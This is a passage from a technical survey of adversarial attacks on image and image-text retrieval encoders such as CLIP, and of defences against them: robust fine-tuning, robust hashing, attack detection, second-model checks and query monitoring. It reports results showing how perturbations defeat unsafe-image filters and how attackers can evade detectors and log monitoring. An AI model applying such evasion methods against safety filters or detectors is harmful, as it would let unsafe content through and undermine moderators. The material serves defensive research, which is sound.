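min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ of ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖² ],

where f is the encoder in training and f₀ is a fixed copy of the original. FARE needs no labels or texts, so an operator could train it on an unlabelled collection, which centre-code training can't use directly. It also avoids the collapse that Zhou and colleagues saw in ranking networks. Giving every picture the same descriptor would not reduce the loss to zero, because each picture has its own fixed target.

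A bound from the same paper shows why this also protects text search. For any text t with vector g(t),

|cos(f(x′), g(t)) − cos(f₀(x), g(t))| ≤ 2 ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖ / ‖f₀(x)‖.

If a perturbation moves a picture's vector by 5% of its length, the picture's similarity to any query changes by at most 0.1. Schlarmann and colleagues state this bound for unaltered pictures, but it holds for any two vectors. In ImageBind, a random image and a random text had an average similarity of 0.014, while an image and its own caption had 0.311. An unrelated picture's vector would therefore have to move by about 15% of its length for the picture to look like a typical match. The bound helps only if training keeps the movement that small on new pictures.

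FARE's two passes through ImageNet took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. The text encoder stays the same, so stored text vectors remain valid. But an operator worried about perturbed database images has to re-encode the whole image collection, because the old encoder's vectors for the perturbed images are already wrong.

### What the robust encoders withstand

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested both methods on a search that filters pornography. The system stores 1,500 labelled pictures (a third safe, a third unsafe and a third in between) and gives each query the label of its nearest neighbour. The attacker pulled the query towards 16 pictures of the opposite kind, none of them stored in the system, and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.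 The table gives the share of queries labelled correctly.

| Encoder | Unsafe, unaltered | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, unaltered | Safe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 79.0% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 46.6% |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 50.6% |

FARE barely lowers scores on unaltered pictures here, while TeCoA lowers them by 13 to 15 points. The attack test was fairly demanding because the attacker had the defended encoder's parameters and the changes were twice as large as those in training. An operator who also blocks the in-between pictures might still prefer TeCoA, because under attack 8.2% of unsafe pictures passed as safe with it, compared with 18.6% with FARE.

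Croce and colleagues also repeated the simple attack, which pushes a query's descriptor away from the original, on the Oxford and Paris landmarks. With changes of up to 4 steps, ordinary CLIP's mAP fell almost to zero. The robust encoders kept much more of their score but did slightly worse on unaltered queries.

Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy. On a set of questions about which of two pictures looks more like a third, ordinary CLIP matched people's answers 87.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for CLIP trained with FARE and 92.3% for CLIP trained with TeCoA. Croce and colleagues suspect that the training suppresses fine patterns that people don't use when they compare pictures. In ordinary classification, however, both methods lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures.

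LipSim, a similarity measure with a mathematical guarantee of protection against small changes, reduced accuracy much more. It recognised only 65.8% of unaltered unsafe pictures and 26.2% under the same attack.

All of these searches compare pictures with pictures. For image-text tasks, Schlarmann and colleagues measured how well LLaVA, a language model that uses CLIP's image encoder, described photographs from MS-COCO. With ordinary CLIP, its captioning score fell from 115.5 to 3.1 when the attacker could change pixel values by up to 4 steps. With FARE it fell from 102.4 to 40.9, and with TeCoA from 88.3 to 35.3. This is useful evidence for systems in which a model processes the retrieved image, but it doesn't measure how often a typed query would find the right picture among thousands.

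These results also don't measure protection against hubs, the stored images that rank first for many text queries. The hub experiments allowed changes of up to 16 steps, four times the size used in FARE's training. In the similarity test, Croce and colleagues found that large enough perturbations reduced the robust encoders' accuracy to zero. People who upload their own pictures can make large changes because nobody else has the original to compare.

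A robust encoder may at least make such changes easier to see. Croce and colleagues adjusted grey noise to match a text. With ordinary CLIP, the result still looked like noise, while with the robust encoders it was a recognisable picture of the subject. To fool a robust encoder, an attacker might therefore have to draw something that resembles the query, which a moderator could notice. The evidence for this is a set of examples rather than a count of successful attacks.

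### Robust encoders from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods mostly try to preserve more of CLIP's original abilities. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes how earlier methods differ in training. The original TeCoA used two PGD steps and perturbations of only 1/255, and it works better with ten steps and a different optimiser. TGA-ZSR trained on 64×64-pixel images and did worse when its set-up was applied to ImageNet. Differences in training can therefore distort a comparison between two objectives, as they did with defences for hash codes.

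*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) perturbs each training picture against a group of descriptions rather than a single template such as "A photo of a dog". Perturbations that fool CLIP when it compares the picture with the template may fail against several fuller descriptions, so training on them teaches the encoder less. People phrase the same search in many ways, so training with a group of descriptions should resemble real use more closely.

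*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that training on a classification dataset differs too much from how CLIP first learned, which limits how well robustness transfers to new tasks. Its method, AdvFLYP, instead trains on image-text pairs from the web. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) limits how far each image's vector may drift, based on how the original text encoder responds near the image.

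These methods aim at zero-shot classification, choosing the closest of a fixed list of class names. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), for example, reports accuracy on ImageNet and 14 other datasets, mainly with changes of 1 step. An encoder that fails this test would probably fail in a search engine too, but one that passes could still fail there, because captions can be much closer together than class names. "Dog" and "aeroplane" are far apart, while a collection of captions may contain "a dog on a beach", "two dogs on a beach" and "a dog by a lake", so a much smaller movement of the image's embedding can put the wrong caption first.

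A robust image encoder also does not protect against altered text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP needs a robust text encoder too. Its examples change a character or two, turning "hard hats" into "$ard hats" and "pulley" into "!ulley". People make such mistakes by accident, so training the text encoder to handle them could help even a search engine that nobody attacks.

### Robust hash codes for pictures and texts

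DSARH is the most direct continuation of the hashing work. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe it in *Deep Supervised Adversarial Robust Hashing for Retrieval*, a manuscript submitted to a journal in 2024. They train one network for images and one for texts, and measure search under attack from image to text and from text to image.

The loss for an image and a text uses the same two penalties as Li, Deng and colleagues' attack, but the other way round. With Γ again standing for half the inner product of the outputs, it is log(1 + e^(−Γ)) for a related pair and log(1 + e^Γ) for an unrelated one. DSARH perturbs each training image in the direction that damages these relationships, then minimises

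L(images, texts) + λ · L(perturbed images, texts).

It adds similar terms for pairs of images and an ordinary term for pairs of texts. The perturbation disrupts an image's relation to both texts and other images at once. This matters because Li, Deng and colleagues had shown that an attacker can disrupt image-text search while leaving image-only search almost intact.

The next table gives mAP on MS-COCO with 64-bit codes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues altered only images, because the datasets store each text as a list of numbers instead of editable words.

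| Network | Image query, unaltered | Image query, attacked | Text query, unaltered | Text query, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCMH | 62.3% | 44.6% | 61.9% | 36.1% |
| SSAH | 73.1% | 42.3% | 71.9% | 24.8% |
| UCCH | 62.7% | 32.5% | 66.6% | 36.6% |
| DSARH | 73.4% | 64.1% | 73.2% | 61.6% |

Under attack, DSARH loses 9 to 12 points, while the undefended networks lose 18 to 47. It also matches or beats them on unaltered queries. The DSARH paper credits adversarial training, which it says teaches the network features that link pictures and words more reliably. The networks differ in other ways, but a second experiment supports the claim. Accuracy on unaltered queries rose when Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added some adversarial training and fell again when they gave it too much weight.

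The same training reduced accuracy on unaltered queries in image retrieval. On NUS-WIDE with 32-bit codes, DSARH scored 65.2% on these queries, compared with 86.4% for ADSH, an undefended method. Under attack, DSARH scored 46.8% and ADSH 27.3%. On MS-COCO, the loss on unaltered queries was only about 1 point. How much accuracy is lost therefore depends on the collection as well as on the kind of search.

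The 64.1% in the table probably overstates DSARH's robustness, because it comes from the attack that DSARH trained against. On NUS-WIDE with 128-bit codes, that attack lowered DSARH's mAP for image queries from 75.8% to 67.3%, but DACM, an attack by other researchers, lowered it to 61.3%. DSARH still did much better than UCCH, which fell to 49.2% under DACM. These tests only used attacks designed to make the results wrong, so they don't show how well DSARH resists an attacker who wants a particular result.

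### Which signs of an attack remain without hash codes?

Xiao, Wang and Gao (2023), in *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval*, chose to detect attacks because adversarial training cost their hashing network too much accuracy. Their detector rejects a query if any of three measurements looks unusual:

- the average Hamming distance from the query to its top results,
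- the quantization loss (how far the outputs are from +1 or −1),
- the distance between the network's outputs for the query and for a blurred copy.

An untargeted attack pushes a picture's code towards the opposite of the original, where there are usually few pictures. Calculations for 64-bit codes in an idealised network place such a code 20 to 44 bits from every other category, so a distance check can detect that its top results are unusually far away. A targeted attack passes this check because its code lands among those of genuine pictures, but its quantization loss is unusually small because the attacker pushes each output closer to +1 or −1 than ordinary pictures' outputs get.

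CLIP's vectors don't have to be close to +1 or −1, so this second sign disappears. The table shows how much detection could worsen without it, using the average detection rates on four collections with changes of up to 32 steps.

| Measurements | Untargeted attacks detected | Targeted attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring only | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Blurring and distance to results | 97.8% | 85.1% |
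| All three | 99.4% | 98.8% |

Without the quantization loss, the detector misses about 15% of targeted attacks instead of about 1%. Targeted attacks matter most to someone who wants to promote a picture.

The other two measurements have close equivalents in a joint embedding. An operator can compare the vectors of a picture and a blurred copy, or check whether the two retrieve the same results. Zhang, Jha and colleagues' figures suggest that this would work against an attacker who hasn't prepared for it. Illusions were far less similar to their blurred copies than ordinary photographs were to their altered copies, although designing the illusions to survive JPEG compression removed much of the difference.

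A check on the distance to the top results needs separate limits for text and picture queries, because genuine image-text matches have low similarity scores. Their low scores also make an unusually high one suspicious. An illusion with changes of 4 steps had a similarity of 0.87 to its false label, about three times the usual score for a correct label. However, an attacker can stop at 0.35, which is often enough to rank first.

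A large search engine may compress CLIP's vectors with product quantization, which again creates a quantization loss, the distance between a vector and the list entries that replace it. An attack probably wouldn't make this loss unusually small, as it did with hashing, because the attacker aims at a text's vector, not at a list entry. The loss might instead become unusually large if the operator built the list from image vectors alone, since a picture that has moved into the region of the texts will have no suitable entry nearby. This is a prediction from the geometry, and it applies better to strong illusions than to hubs, which move less far. Xiao and colleagues' detection rates can't confirm it, because their networks learned to produce binary codes.

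An attacker who knows how the detector for hash codes works can sometimes evade even the full version. When Xiao and colleagues added all three of its measurements to the attack's loss, the detection rate fell to about 40% at the best setting for the attacker, but only about 45% of attempts still produced a working perturbation. If the 40% applies to those perturbations, roughly a quarter of all attempts succeeded undetected.

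The thresholds in the main comparison also rejected 5% of legitimate queries. At Pinterest's reported 600 million visual searches a month, that would be 30 million rejected searches.

### Can a second model check the results?

ARIA, the system that traces edited pictures to their originals, passes each match to a second network that compares it with the edited picture. An image-text engine could similarly ask a second model whether each of the first 50 results fits the query. This check could remove a hub and move the genuine results below it up one place. It couldn't restore a picture that the first search missed, so it offers little help against a perturbed query or an attack that hides a rival's product.

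The check is useful only if the second model doesn't fail on the same pictures. Croce and colleagues' work on filtering gives some evidence on this. They combined their FARE encoder with the detector used to remove unsafe pictures from LAION-5B, a large public collection of image-text pairs. The combined filter rejects a picture if either one classifies it as unsafe. The next table gives the share of correct decisions, this time without the in-between category.

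| Detector | Unsafe, unaltered | Unsafe, attacked | Safe, unaltered | Safe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's | 99.6% | 28.2% | 98.2% | 13.1% |
| CLIP with FARE | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| Both | 99.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 9.3% |

Under attack, LAION's detector missed 71.8% of unsafe pictures and the FARE encoder missed 17.2%. If these failures were unrelated, the two models would both miss the same picture about 12% of the time. They did so 9% of the time, so they didn't tend to fail on the same pictures.

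Croce and colleagues attacked each detector separately and counted a picture as caught if at least one of them resisted, which gave the 91.0%. The attack on LAION's detector used only its CLIP encoder and ignored the classifier on top. An attack that included the classifier fooled that detector on every unsafe picture. Against such an attack, only the FARE encoder's 82.8% is guaranteed. The combined score could still be higher, because a single perturbation has to fool both detectors, which is harder than fooling each one separately.

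The last column shows a different risk, which is that an attacker can get a harmless picture rejected by fooling only one of the two models. This worked for more than 90% of safe pictures. On a shopping site, a seller who could alter a rival's photographs might get them removed this way.

The best second model is robust on its own and has a different kind of encoder from the first. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two models that can answer questions about pictures, both use the original CLIP encoder, so an operator who checks CLIP's results with one of them may be using the same encoder twice. Illusions didn't transfer between unrelated encoder families, so a model with a different kind of encoder should stop an attacker who hasn't prepared for it. But an attacker who knows both encoders can target them together, as Zhang, Jha and colleagues did with two versions of CLIP.

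### What can an operator see in the query log?

Attacks that rely on a search engine's responses produce a recognisable pattern of queries. QAIR submits many slightly different versions of one picture, and the attack on Amazon's Titan encoder needed thousands. An operator could store the vectors of recent queries and look for long runs of near-duplicates from one account. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts or send them more slowly, but the attack would then take more effort or time.

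None of this helps when the engine uses a public encoder. In Croce and colleagues' filtering test, the attacker needed only the encoder and 16 example pictures, and never saw the stored collection or sent a trial query. Creating a hub takes a set of likely captions and one upload. The attacker does all the calculations on his own computer before sending the perturbed picture, so the engine's log contains a single ordinary request.

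An operator can still find a hub afterwards by counting results as well as queries in the log. In the ImageBind test, one adversarial hub ranked first for about 200 times as many queries as the strongest natural hub. A hub restricted to one subject would stand out far less, particularly on a site where a popular product also appears in many searches.

The final table compares the defences. "Informed attacker" means one who knows about the defence and adapts the attack to it.

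| Defence | Evidence in image-only retrieval | Evidence in joint embeddings | Cost | Tested against an informed attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Centre codes raised mAP under attack on MS-COCO from 8.9% to 34.2% | FARE raised recognition of attacked unsafe pictures from 4.2% to 75.0%; DSARH kept an mAP of 64.1% in image-to-text search | Further training and encoding the collection again; sometimes lower accuracy | Yes, but only up to a fixed size of change |
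| Detection | Three measurements caught 98.8% of targeted attacks on hash codes | Illusions differ strongly from their blurred copies | A second encoding and search per query; false alarms | Yes for hash codes, where detection fell to about 40%; for illusions, only preparation for JPEG |
| Second model | ARIA's system kept a recall of 85.1% under attack with a defended comparison network | A second detector raised recognition of attacked unsafe pictures from 82.8% to 91.0% | Another model to run; more harmless pictures rejected | Partly, because the main test ignored one detector's classifier |
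| Query monitoring | QAIR's repeated searches would be visible, but this is an argument, not a measurement | Cannot reveal a perturbation computed on a public encoder | Storing and comparing queries; false alarms | No |
| Certified protection | Guarantees the first result against very small changes | LipSim recognised 65.8% of unaltered unsafe pictures, compared with 91.6% for CLIP | Lower accuracy; smoothing also needs many encodings per query | The guarantee covers every attacker, but only up to its stated size |
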